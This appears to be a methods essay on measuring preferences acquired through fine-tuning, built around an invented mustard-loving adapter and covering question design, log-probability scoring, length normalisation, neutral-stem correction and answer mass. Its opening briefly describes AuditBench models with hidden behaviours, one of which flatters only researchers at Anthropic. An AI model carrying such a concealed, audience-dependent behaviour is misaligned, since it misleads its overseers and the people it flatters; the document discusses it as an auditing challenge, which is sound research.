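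Including the right situations in the test is simpler, but requires guessing what they are. Kane and colleagues also examined 13 models from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours. Even with prompts designed to trigger each behaviour, only seven showed it in more than half their replies and clearly more often than the original model. One of the seven gives only favourable feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and normal feedback to everyone else. If the test questions never identified the person asking, this model would appear normal.

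The forum posts are the best guide to choosing questions for the mustard model. If most of the posts are about barbecues, the questions should include barbecues that the posts don't describe. A model that picks mustard only at barbecues doesn't meet our definition of an acquired preference, which requires the change to appear on questions unlike the training text. We would still report this result as a preference for mustard at barbecues.

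### Building the question set

A good question set therefore varies the request, the wording and the topic separately:

1. **Write several requests.** Ask the model to name a condiment, to recommend some and then pick one, and to do something practical, such as writing a shopping list.
2. **Use two groups of topics.** The first group comes from the forum, such as hot dogs and barbecues. The second consists of topics the posts never mention, perhaps dumplings and tuna sandwiches. Every request should cover both groups.
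3. **Paraphrase each question two or three times.** As before, these wordings count as one question in the statistics.
4. **Keep the format instructions the same within each request.** An instruction such as "Reply with one word only" can change the answer more than a paraphrase does.

If another model paraphrases a forced-choice question, it needs to see the answer options. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol misunderstood an incomplete survey question when it saw it without the options. None of its five rewrites fitted the original answers, whereas all five did when it also saw the options. The study's procedure then includes a separate check of whether the options make sense as answers to the new question.

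Yes-or-no questions also need a reversed version. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when models decide to act, replaced "wise" with words such as "unwise" and "mistake" to separate a model's judgement from a habit of giving one answer word. A model that prefers mustard should say yes when asked whether mustard would be a good choice for a sandwich and no when asked whether it would be a mistake. If fine-tuning has made "yes" more common for both questions, the model has become more likely to agree with any question, not to prefer mustard.

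Results should appear separately for each request and each group of topics. The three invented models below have the same average shift of 9 points, but for different reasons:

| What the model learned | Name, forum topics | Name, new topics | Pick, forum topics | Pick, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustard is common | 17 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Mustard suits the forum's topics | 18 | 1 | 15 | 2 |
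| Mustard is preferable in general | 8 | 10 | 11 | 7 |

With 20 topics in each column, three wordings of each question and ten replies to each wording, this design takes 2,400 replies per model. If the rates vary between topics as much as in the earlier example with 40 questions, each shift in the table has a standard error of about 3 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a 17-point shift from a 1-point shift, but the differences within the last row could easily be due to chance.

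## Scoring answers by their log-probability

The design above takes 2,400 replies per model and could still miss a change in a rare answer. Instead of sampling, a researcher who can run the model directly can write the prompt up to the point where the answer would begin, run the model once, and read the probability it gives to each possible answer. Sampling only estimates this probability from many draws.

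### Scoring a letter or a whole answer

Researchers usually record the natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 100% has a log-probability of 0, and a probability of 5% has one of −3.0. For a question with lettered options, the score of option A is

log P("A" | x)

where x is the prompt, including the list of options. The alternative is to score the text of the answer itself. If answer a consists of the tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, its log-probability is

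log P(a | x) = Σₜ log P(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Each term is the log-probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose "relish" is split into two tokens, "rel" and "ish". If the model gives "rel" a probability of 2%, and "ish" a probability of 90% after "rel", then "relish" has a probability of 1.8% and a log-probability of −4.0. Because the researcher supplies the whole text, one run of the model gives every term.

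Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compare three formats, which would look like this for condiments:

| Format | Prompt | Scored text |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The question alone | "mustard", "ketchup" |
| Multiple choice | The question and a lettered list | "A", "B" |
| Hybrid | The question and a list without letters | "mustard", "ketchup" |

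The multiple-choice format introduces position and label bias, which rotation scoring reduces. The cloze format avoids both biases because it doesn't list the options. However, the model then can't compare the options, and the length and spelling of each answer affect its score.

The choice between the cloze and multiple-choice formats can matter a great deal. Qian and colleagues ranked six small Norwegian models twice, once using each format, and the second ranking largely reversed the first. The two setups also differed in other ways, such as how they averaged the scores. Across their experiments, the cloze format gave the more useful signal for models with 2 billion parameters, while multiple choice became more competitive for larger ones.

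### Adapters trained on raw text

The mustard adapter was trained on forum posts, and further training on raw text can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, including an instruction to answer with a letter. This is a reason to score the text of the adapter's answers instead of their letters.

Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *From Retrieval to Weights*. They trained 150 adapters for Qwen3-0.6B, each on the web pages in one person's search history, to see whether the model would then answer knowledge questions as that person did. They first tested their scoring on a small set of control questions in which every answer appeared equally often in every position. When they scored the answer letters, the adapted models got 25% right, which is the chance level. When they scored the text of the options, the same models got 70 to 72% right, and the original model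 got 50%. The adapted models could still tell the answers apart but could no longer show this through letters.

A fine-tuned model that picks answer letters at random could appear to have gained a preference for the target. Suppose the original model chooses mustard over ketchup 31% of the time. With the order of the options balanced, the fine-tuned model will choose mustard 50% of the time, a shift of 19 points towards mustard.

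Lettered options can also fail in models without such an adapter. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026), language models were asked to pick the option that best hinted at a hidden pair of objects. In all 32 combinations that Huynh tested, their choices with lettered options were no more consistent across different orders than chance. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reports the opposite failure, in which adapters trained to produce the right letter were less accurate when the researchers ranked the answer texts instead. So it's worth giving both the original and the fine-tuned model some easy control questions, such as which of four condiments is yellow, and using a format in which both can answer them.

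### Answers too rare to sample

Even 2,000 replies could easily miss the earlier rise in "harissa" from one reply in 100,000 to one in 2,000. The researcher would need about a million replies from the original model to see the word even ten times. The researcher can measure the same rise in log-probability, from −11.5 to −7.6, by running each model once.

Log-probabilities also show changes that don't alter the model's top answer, such as when the probability of mustard rises from 2% to 8% but ketchup remains the most likely answer. Qian and colleagues make the same point about accuracy, which stays flat while a right answer gains probability, then jumps when that answer becomes the most likely. Parikh used log-probabilities to follow brand preferences through training because they gave a figure for every brand category at every stage, including base models.

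Reading probabilities removes the error from random variation in replies, but not the error from the choice of questions or the variation between training seeds. Even a real fifty-fold increase may not matter in practice if the answer is still as rare as "harissa" is here.

The prompt also has to lead naturally into the answer. An instruction-tuned model might start its reply with "I'd go with", so "mustard" can have a low probability as the first word even if the model prefers it. Parikh avoided this by starting the reply with "I'd pick" and measuring the probability of each brand after that.

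### The length problem

Every additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so longer answers tend to score lower. The usual remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, but this can reverse the result. Suppose "mustard" is one token with a log-probability of −3.0, and "relish" is the two-token answer from before:

| | Mustard | Relish |
|---|---|---|
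| Log-probability of each token | −3.0 | −3.9, −0.1 |
| Sum | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Mean per token | −3.0 | −2.0 |

"Mustard" has the higher summed log-probability, but "relish" has the higher mean per token. The sum is the model's actual log-probability for each string, so this model would write "mustard" 2.7 times as often as "relish". "Relish" has the higher mean because its second token is almost certain given the first. That token barely changes the sum but doubles the token count by which the sum is divided.

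*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), a study of how models learn grammar, concludes that dividing a verb's log-probability by its number of tokens seems to overcorrect for length. For some verbs in the study, the singular form took two tokens and the plural took one. After the early stages of training, the singular form of these verbs always had the higher mean log-probability per token.

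Another option is to divide by the number of characters, which gives −0.43 for mustard and −0.67 for relish, so mustard again scores higher. *Punching Above Their Weight* found that this often ranked answers better than the mean per token on two standard tests, though not in every case. When a test has right answers, a researcher can check each rule against them and choose the one that works best. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) also tunes the weight of a length term separately for each language and task. A preference test has no right answers, so trying several rules and keeping one would amount to choosing the result.

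It is better to avoid the problem. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) does so by giving all the candidate answers the same format and number of tokens, then using the plain sum. This is easy for answers like "16-bit" and harder for condiments. Wu and colleagues, whose questionnaire replies were whole sentences, used the mean per token:

score(r | c) = (1/|r|) Σₜ log P(rₜ | c, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Here c is the situation and question, r is the reply, and |r| is the number of tokens in the reply. They also wrote the six replies to each item to be similar in length, so the choice of scoring rule distorts the results less.

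A before-and-after test has a simpler solution, which is to compare the same string in both models. If the log-probability of "relish" rises from −4.0 to −3.2, fine-tuning has made it 2.2 times as likely. The tokens are the same in both models, so any penalty for length cancels out. Dividing each score by the two tokens in "relish" would reduce the gain from 0.8 to 0.4 but couldn't change its direction. Parikh used this method to compare brands across training stages, so a long name such as "Singapore Airlines" was measured only against its own earlier score.

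Length still matters when the researcher compares the gains of different answers. If fine-tuning makes the model slightly more confident in general and adds 0.1 to the log-probability of every token, a one-token answer gains 0.1 and a four-token answer gains 0.4. Using a control answer with the same number of tokens as the target avoids this difference.

### Spellings and synonyms

A model can express one choice in many ways, such as "mustard", "Mustard", "some Dijon" or "the yellow stuff", and these strings share the probability between them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) identified this as a problem for scoring answers by their log-probability. One of its examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a model that knows the answer will give most of its probability to "bathtub", which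 isn't on the list. In another example, GPT-3 prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but prefers "Canada" when the correct option is written as "U.S. of A."

Comparing one string across two models doesn't remove this problem, because fine-tuning can change how a model spells things. Suppose the forum's members rarely use capitals:

| String | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
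| "mustard" | 6% | 11% |
| "Mustard" | 6% | 2% |
| "Dijon" | 3% | 2% |
| Total | 15% | 15% |

The string "mustard" has nearly doubled, but the model is no more likely to choose mustard.

Parikh's solution was to combine the probabilities of a brand's common spellings. The researcher has to add the probabilities, not their logarithms, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If one string begins with another, adding both counts some replies twice. For example, the probability that an answer starts with "Dijon" already includes answers that start with "Dijon mustard". *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) instead relies on prompts with consistent formatting and the spaces that would normally precede each answer. That helps with trivial variants but not with synonyms.

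Holtzman and colleagues also tried reversing the question and the answer. The prompt "The bar closed because" can continue with "it was 3 AM" or "it was 3:30 AM". These mean nearly the same thing, but GPT-3 gave them log-probabilities of about −16 and −20. When the researchers put the reason first and scored "the bar closed" after it, the log-probability was about −12 for both versions. The scored string was the same in both cases, so the two wordings no longer competed for probability.

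The mustard test could also use this method by scoring the words "is my favourite condiment" after "Mustard" and after "Ketchup". But forum members probably write that exact sentence about mustard, so a high score could just reflect memorization.

### Dividing by a neutral stem

Most questions can't easily run backwards, so Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that approximates the reversal. The researcher scores each answer twice, once after the question and once after a neutral stem, and divides the first probability by the second. In logarithms this is a subtraction:

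corrected score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral stem)

The result, called domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much more likely the question makes the answer. A clumsy string such as "U.S. of A." has a low probability both with and without the question, so the effects of its wording and length largely cancel.

"Domain-conditional" refers to the choice of stem. Scores for the answers with no context varied wildly, so Holtzman and colleagues chose a short stem that suits the task, usually the end of the prompt. In the bar example the stem was "because", and for one set of questions it was "the answer is:".

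The correction gave the best or joint best accuracy on 10 of 16 tests with the largest GPT-3. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while scoring by mean log-probability per token reached 77.2%. Holtzman and colleagues think this is because HellaSwag's wrong continuations are strange in themselves, so how likely a continuation is in general helps to identify the right answer, and the correction removes that information.

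Five years later, the method is one of several in use. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to three standard tests, including OpenBookQA, with "Answer:" as the stem, and divides by the number of characters on five others, including HellaSwag. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* mixes the corrected and uncorrected scores in proportions that vary by task. Qian and colleagues include it as one of three ways to adjust scores, and note that the corrected score is no longer a true probability and can exceed 1.

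In a preference test, the correction can show whether a word has become more likely as an answer or more likely everywhere. Suppose training raises the probability of "mustard" from 0.02 to 0.08 after "What should I put on my sandwich?":

| | After the question | After the neutral stem | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |
| After, more likely everywhere | 0.08 | 0.004 | 20 |
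| After, more likely as an answer | 0.08 | 0.001 | 80 |

In the middle row, "mustard" has become four times as likely both after the sandwich question and after a stem unrelated to food, so the ratio is unchanged. Priming would produce this pattern, and the uncorrected score can't distinguish it from the one in the last row.

In the search-history study, Wigbels and colleagues compared the models' choices on 36 four-option questions with the answers of the person whose pages each adapter was trained on. When answers were scored by mean log-probability per token, the adapters raised the rate of matching answers from 27.1% to 32.1%. When the scores were corrected using the German for "Answer:" as a neutral stem, the rate went from 33.7% to 32.9%, a change that could be due to chance. The correction helped the original model much more than the adapted ones, so most of the apparent gain came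 from the original model's bias toward certain generic answers. The adapted models also gave more probability to the answers people had chosen. The correction shrank this improvement by about two thirds, but it remained significant.

The ratio can mislead when the target is already a likely answer. Suppose "mustard" has a probability of 50% after the question and 0.1% after the stem, and training multiplies its odds by four in both places. The probabilities become 80% and 0.4%, so the ratio falls from 500 to 200, as if the question now favoured mustard less. This happens because a probability of 50% can't quadruple. Using log-odds in both terms fixes the problem, because both rise by 1.4 and the difference between them stays the same.

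### When the correction removes too much

The main objection to the correction is that a real preference might show in every context. A model that loves mustard might give "mustard" more probability after the neutral stem as well as after the question, and the subtraction would then remove the preference the test is meant to measure. In HellaSwag, too, the general likelihood of a string was part of the answer.

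This objection is central to interpreting the neutral-stem result from Wu and colleagues' belief study. With "Say something." as the stem, the correction cut the shift in Llama 3.1 8B from 22.0 points to 6.1. Among choices with the same tone as the training, it cut the trained belief's share from about 50% to 35.9%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

Their explanation, that the belief had become largely independent of the situation, is reasonable for a belief about oneself, because a person can feel worthless without a trigger such as a late bus. The prompt "Say something." may not be neutral here, since it gives a model trained to express worthlessness a good opportunity to do so. The explanation also fits their finding that none of the ten models showed the beliefs more strongly in the situations that should be most relevant to them, such as achievement for "incapable" and "capable".

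The other explanation, that certain phrases had become more likely everywhere, would also account for why the situation made so little difference. A version of the questionnaire about other people gives this explanation some support. The models' judgements of Jordan, who never appeared in the training text, shifted about as much as their judgements of themselves. A belief about themselves shouldn't change how they judge Jordan, although a gloomy view of people in general might.

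The models' answers to factual questions count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the effect depends only on how often a phrase occurred in the training text. "I don't know" appeared in 4 of the 343 training replies for "incapable" and in 5 of those for "worthless", yet training on "incapable" had the larger effect on how often a model chose that answer. But the measure was again the probability of a fixed reply, and Wu and colleagues don't report the score for "I don't know" after a neutral stem.

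The corrected result leaves the question open because it comes from one model and one stem, and it can't distinguish a belief that the model expresses everywhere from words that it has come to use everywhere. It does mean that the 22-point shift alone is weaker evidence of a belief than it first appears.

### Choosing a better stem

A different stem can avoid some of this ambiguity. Parikh measured how much the log-odds of one brand over another rose when the prompt asked for a recommendation instead of asking the model to name a brand. The naming question serves as the neutral stem, and subtracting its score removes the effect of familiarity with a brand as well as the general likelihood of its name. During training on paired answers, the difference grew by 0.36 to 0.92 in log-odds in the three open models Parikh followed, so the preference for the recommended brand didn't come only from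 its name becoming more common. In the mustard test, subtracting the score after "Name a condiment" from the score after "Which condiment would you recommend?" would make the same correction.

If the researcher subtracts the score for the reversed question from the start of the report, a preference that shows in every context adds to the result instead of cancelling. Suppose the researcher scores "mustard" after "Which condiment do you like best?" and subtracts its score after "Which condiment could you most easily do without?", and that both probabilities are 2% before training. Priming might raise both to 8%, which leaves their ratio at 1. A preference for mustard might raise the first to 8% and lower the second to 0.5%, which gives a ratio of 16.

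The reversed question works only if the words "do without" affect the model's answer. This can be checked before any fine-tuning. If the original model gives "ketchup" the highest probability after both questions, it is probably producing the most typical condiment regardless of the wording, and the reversed question is no use for that model.

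## When probabilities and written answers disagree

In the mustard model, mustard may gain 15 points by log-probability but only 2 in sampled replies. This gap is surprising because sampling at temperature 1 draws from the same probabilities that the scoring uses. If both methods use the same prompt and measure the same point in the reply, their results can differ only by chance.

A larger difference must therefore have a cause that the researcher can look for. The sampling software may use a different temperature or discard unlikely tokens, or the scored strings may leave out a common spelling. Often, the model begins its reply with text that the scoring doesn't account for.

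### The 2024 findings

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested whether a model's written answer matched the option letter with the highest probability as the first token of its reply. They gave six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 questions from American opinion surveys, each with the options in ten random orders. The models always wrote their most likely reply, so random sampling couldn't cause a mismatch. To identify the option given in each reply, the researchers fine-tuned another model on hand-labelled replies, and it agreed with the human labels 99% of the time.

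The mismatch rate was 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, and 13.3% for the largest, with 70 billion. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, and the smallest model refused about half the questions. In other cases the model answered but chose a different option from the one with the highest letter probability. Telling the models to start their answers with a single letter lowered the rate in five of the six models.

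Written answers and letter probabilities also disagreed on questions with correct answers. On a general-knowledge test, the smallest Llama 2 model's two answers differed 51.4% of the time. The model scored 41.0% based on its written answers and 34.9% based on its letter probabilities.

In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared how much first-token and written answers changed when they altered the question slightly. Mismatch rates on the same general-knowledge test ranged from 10.2% (Mistral 7B) to 56.8% (Gemma 7B) across four models. When the researchers shuffled the options, the written answers were more consistent in every model except Mistral, where the two were equally consistent. In the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, the written answers were also less biased towards particular letters than first-token answers corrected with PriDe.

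Gemma usually starts its replies with "Answer:", so its first token is rarely a letter. Its accuracy was 30.2% measured by letter probabilities (not far above the 25% expected from guessing) and 50.8% measured by its written answers. Reading the third token instead of the first made Gemma's answers only slightly more robust, so reading the wrong token can't be the whole explanation.

Consistency is also an imperfect way to decide which method is better, because a refusal stays the same however the options are ordered. In the opinion survey, the smallest Llama 2 model was among the most consistent in its written answers, but it also refused more often than any other model.

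These models are from 2023 and early 2024, so their mismatch rates are a poor guide to current models. But the same problem can occur whenever fine-tuning changes how a model starts its replies.

### Answer mass

Answer mass is the total probability the model assigns to the answers being scored. If the letters A and B each have a probability of 30%, the answer mass is 60%, and the other 40% goes to replies that start differently.

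Minder and colleagues found that further training can greatly reduce the answer mass, which is the total probability of the option letters. They trained their small models on chemistry text, then tested them on 60 questions with four options each. The answer mass fell from 0.599 to 0.135 in the model that had seen reflections on values throughout its original training, and from 0.857 to 0.123 in the model trained without them. After the chemistry training, the most likely replies began with ordinary sentences.

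The models could still choose between the actions. Minder and colleagues reworded the question and started the reply with "The best course of action is option", after which a letter is the natural next token. Six other openings worked about as well. They raised the first model's score from 40.1% to between 55.3% and 56.6%, although its weights hadn't changed. A researcher who kept the old prompt would have underestimated the model by about 15 points and might have blamed the chemistry text. A fair comparison would also use the new opening with the model from before the chemistry training, since that model's score might rise too.

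The mustard adapter learned from raw forum posts, so it could have the same problem. Low answer mass is easy to miss because researchers usually divide each answer's probability by the total, which makes the scores add up to 100% however small the total was. This can create an apparent preference:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the letter for mustard | 30% | 2% |
| Probability of the letter for ketchup | 30% | 1% |
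| Answer mass | 60% | 3% |
| Mustard's share of the answer mass | 50% | 67% |
| Mustard's share of replies that start with a sentence | 50% | 50% |
| Mustard's share of all replies | 50% | 50.5% |

Mustard seems to have gained 17 points, but its share of the model's actual replies has risen by only half a point. The apparent gain comes from a one-point difference between two letters that the model now hardly ever writes.

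More generally, let M be the answer mass, s the target's share of it, and q the target's share of the replies that start in some other way. The target's share of all replies is then

T = M × s + (1 − M) × q

and the error from using s instead of T is

s − T = (1 − M) × (s − q)

Low answer mass does no harm if the model chooses the target equally often whether its reply starts with an answer letter or with something else. If the two rates differ, an answer mass of 3% puts the letter-based estimate off by 97% of the difference. The researcher can't tell from the letter probabilities alone whether the rates differ, because measuring q, the rate for replies that start with something else, requires replies that the model has written out.

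### Low answer mass in the grafting study

In the grafting study, Nutter and colleagues compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" for names such as Orrenhaus Labs. They used seven wordings, each ending in an unfinished answer such as "It is". The median combined probability of the two answers was below 5% for four of the wordings in Qwen3-14B and five in Llama 3.3 70B.

To check whether this distorted their results, they had the models continue the same prompts in their own words. They tested 125 names, taking eight samples at temperature 0.8 for each combination of name, wording and system prompt. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each reply claimed that the named thing existed.

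Across 72 combinations of model, training stage, training method and type of name, the two measures correlated at 0.974. Both also showed that, immediately after training on the documents, direct training had made the models believe in more unreal things than grafting had. The high correlation is only limited evidence that the measures match, because the groups ranged from real things, which nearly always scored above 90%, to made-up ones that started close to zero. The two measures could differ considerably in size and still put such groups in the same order.

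The table shows how much direct training raised belief in two types of name, in percentage points:

| Model and type of name | By probability | In judged samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, made-up | 54 | 57 |
| Qwen3-14B, well-known fiction | 46 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, made-up | 50 | 54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, well-known fiction | 36 | 16 |

Probabilities and written answers nearly agree on made-up names, but for well-known fiction the written answers show a much smaller effect. Perhaps this is because a model can continue "It is" in more ways when the subject is Harry Potter, such as "a series of novels" or "a character by J. K. Rowling", which are outside the answer mass. The difference in temperature and an adjustment for answer length in the probability scores may also contribute.

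The result from judged samples depends on how "unknown" verdicts are counted, so the samples aren't a fixed standard either. Nutter and colleagues normally left out replies that the judge labeled "unknown". For made-up names in Llama, this removed 68% of the directly trained model's replies but only 29% of the grafted model's. On the remaining replies, the directly trained model's belief was 59.7 points higher than the grafted model's. Counting "unknown" as a denial reduced the difference to 43.9 points, almost the same as the 43.8 measured by probability, and counting it as half a belief reduced it to 24.6. The directly trained model's belief was higher in every case, but the size of the difference depended more on the counting rule than on whether it was measured by probabilities or samples.

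### Closer agreement

The two measures agreed more closely in Minder and colleagues' check of rotation scoring, where a larger model scored 92.5% by log-probability and 90.8% in its written answers. On the hardest third of the 240 questions, it scored 85.0% and 84.8%.

Similar totals don't guarantee similar answers, however. The model got 222 questions right by one method and 218 by the other, so the two methods could have disagreed on as few as 4 questions or as many as 40. In Wang, Ma and colleagues' results, the largest Llama 2 model scored 55.6% in writing and 53.9% by first-token probability, also a difference of 1.7 points, but the two methods gave different answers on 13.2% of the questions. A comparison of the two methods on the mustard test should therefore go question by question.

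In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer opinion surveys as members of various demographic groups, and normally read the answers from log-probabilities. As a check, they had OLMo 2 7B write 100 answers to each question and compared how often it chose each option with the probability it assigned to that option. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability would have to move between options, and how far, to make the two sets match. The average distance was 0.034, while random answers were about 0.25 away from those of real people.

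That result is about as good as 100 replies allow. If a model is evenly split between two options, the share of 100 replies choosing either one will differ from 50% by about 4 points on average, a distance of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Lutz and colleagues checked only one of their five models, the one whose answers best matched real people's. Gemma 3 27B would have been a harder test. When asked to describe itself in an assigned role, it often refused or answered as an AI assistant, and with some prompts it did so every time.

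The comparison is less clear in the belief-training study. Its main results come from scoring ready-made replies, and those scores distinguished between the trained beliefs. Wu and colleagues also used established self-report scales, which ask for ratings. The ratings became more positive or negative to match the trained belief, but they didn't distinguish between beliefs about worth, connection and competence.

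A rating may be too crude to show the distinction, and the ready-made sentences may exaggerate it if training has made certain phrases more likely, as the neutral-stem result suggested. The scales and the questionnaire also use different questions, so the method of answering may not be the only cause of the disagreement. A mustard test could include having the model rate several condiments from 1 to 10. If all the scores rise by the same amount after training, the model's preference has increased for condiments in general, not for mustard in particular.

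### Brand preferences at each training stage

In the brand study, when a preference seems to appear depends on whether it is measured with samples or probabilities. Parikh wanted to know which stage of training teaches models to pick Brooks over Nike. For each of the 26 categories where the models' pick differs from the brand they name, Parikh gave three open models a list of both brands and a third, and started the reply with "I'd pick". The table shows the picked brand's share of the two brands' combined probability, averaged over both orders of the list. The last column is in percentage points, with 90% intervals.

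| Model | Base model | After example conversations | Change during training on paired answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 (7 to 25) |

Reinforcement learning made little further difference. Parikh concludes that training on paired answers moves the pick, even though the pairs hardly mention these brands.

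The runner-up problem probably doesn't explain this, because the picked brand was the base model's second choice in only two or three of the 26 categories.

The preference may instead come from the models that judged the training answers. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu's training data, and training on them moved Tulu's picks 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14). To find out which brands those were, Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. The OLMo data have no single judge. A similar test with Qwen 3 32B, which wrote many of the preferred answers in those data, found no clear effect.

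Parikh then compared probabilities with sampled picks. This test used lists of recommendations that each model had written after the example conversations, with five sampled picks per list:

| Model and method | After example conversations | After paired answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, sampled | 34% | 36% | 42% |
| OLMo 3 7B, by probability | 37% | 51% | 50% |
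| Tulu 3 8B, sampled | 38% | 49% | 55% |
| Tulu 3 8B, by probability | 42% | 51% | 51% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, sampled | 46% | 61% | 61% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, by probability | 45% | 58% | 58% |

The methods agree to within 4 points for Tulu and the larger OLMo. In OLMo 3 7B, training on paired answers raised the picked brand's share by 14 points when measured by probability, but by only 2 points in the samples. Someone looking only at the samples would conclude that reinforcement learning had changed this model's picks. By the end of training, the share had risen by 13 points by probability and 8 in the samples, so the two measures differ on the timing and size of the change but not its direction.

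Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between 36% and 51%. Parikh had 89 to 146 lists per model, so the sampled figure has a standard error of about 5 points at most, even counting the five picks from each list as one. Parikh notes that first-token probabilities and written answers are known to differ in tuned models, but doesn't identify the cause here. Sampling at temperature 1 after the same opening, "I'd pick", could help find it. If the sampled share rose to about 51%, the difference would come from how the model starts its replies when it isn't given an opening.

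### The four outcomes of a cross-check

For the mustard test, we suggest taking both measurements on at least some of the same questions, before and after fine-tuning. There are four possible results:

| What moves towards mustard | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Both | A preference, or an effect of the prompt, of priming or of fine-tuning in general | New wordings and orders, a reversed question and a control model |
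| Only sampled answers | Fewer refusals, a new way of starting replies, unscored spellings or a faulty counting rule | Read replies by hand, then score the answer where the model actually gives it |
| Only log-probabilities | A change too small to show in the samples, a low temperature, low answer mass or a forced opening | Calculate how many target answers to expect, then sample after the scored opening |
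| Neither | No preference, a floor or ceiling, unsuitable questions or a failed adapter | Test the adapter on a training sentence, then ask about the forum's own topics |

If the sampled answers change but the probabilities don't, the first thing to check is whether the model has become more willing to answer. In the earlier example, mustard rose from 12% to 18% of all replies because the model refused less often. Comparing the probabilities of "mustard" and "ketchup" would correctly show no change in the model's preference between them.

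Probabilities and written answers can also disagree when the fine-tuned model starts putting other words before its answer. If it now writes "Honestly? Mustard.", the probability of "mustard" as the first word could fall even as the model gives that answer more often. Scoring the word after "Honestly?" would fix this, but the original model needs to be scored after the same opening for comparison. The two measures can also disagree if the model reasons before its written answers but not before the scored ones.

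If only the log-probabilities move, the researcher can calculate whether the samples should have shown the change. If "mustard" rises from 2% to 8% of replies, 2,000 samples at temperature 1 should contain about 160 mustard answers instead of 40, which is easy to detect. The rise in "harissa" discussed earlier would be too small to detect with that many samples. This calculation has to use the original probabilities, not the shares after dividing by the answer mass.

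With a forced opening, the log-probabilities can also change when the written answers don't. A model whose usual reply is that it has no favourite condiment may give "mustard" a high probability after "I'd pick". The change may be real, but it reflects which condiment the model favours when it has to choose, and users who get the usual reply won't see it.

When neither measure moves, it's worth checking that the software has loaded the adapter. Given the start of the forum's sign-off, "Life is short, pass the", the fine-tuned model should assign "mustard" a much higher probability than the original model does. If it doesn't, the training or the loading has probably failed. If it does, the model has learned the sentence without showing a preference on these questions, and the next step is to try questions about barbecues or other topics the forum discusses.

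### When both methods share a mistake

When the two methods agree, the scoring represents what the model writes after that prompt, but the prompt itself may still be bad. In the earlier example with mustard always listed first, a stronger position bias raised mustard's rate from 73.1% to 88.1%, although the model had no preference. The log-probabilities would show exactly this rise, and 2,000 sampled answers would show it to within a point or two, so both methods would accurately measure position bias rather than preference.

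Wang, Ma and colleagues found something similar when they showed the models how to answer with an example that had a placeholder question and options and ended with "Answer: C". The largest Llama 2 model then gave C the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the researchers instead told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly, so comparing them with the probabilities would have exposed the problem. But when the example ended with "Answer: A/B/C", this meaningless detail shifted both the probabilities and the written answers from C towards A and B.

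It is therefore best to compare the two methods in two steps. The first step uses the same prompts for both methods, to check that the scoring works for both the original and the fine-tuned model. The second uses different prompts for each method. For example, log-probabilities could be measured on menus in every order, and replies could be sampled from open questions or requests for a shopping list. If mustard gains under both methods, neither its place on a menu nor a particular way of starting the reply can explain the whole result.

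The two gains can differ in size because choosing from a menu and writing a shopping list are different tasks. Priming or a general shift away from ketchup could still make mustard more likely in both, so the control model and the model trained on praise for relish need to answer the same questions.
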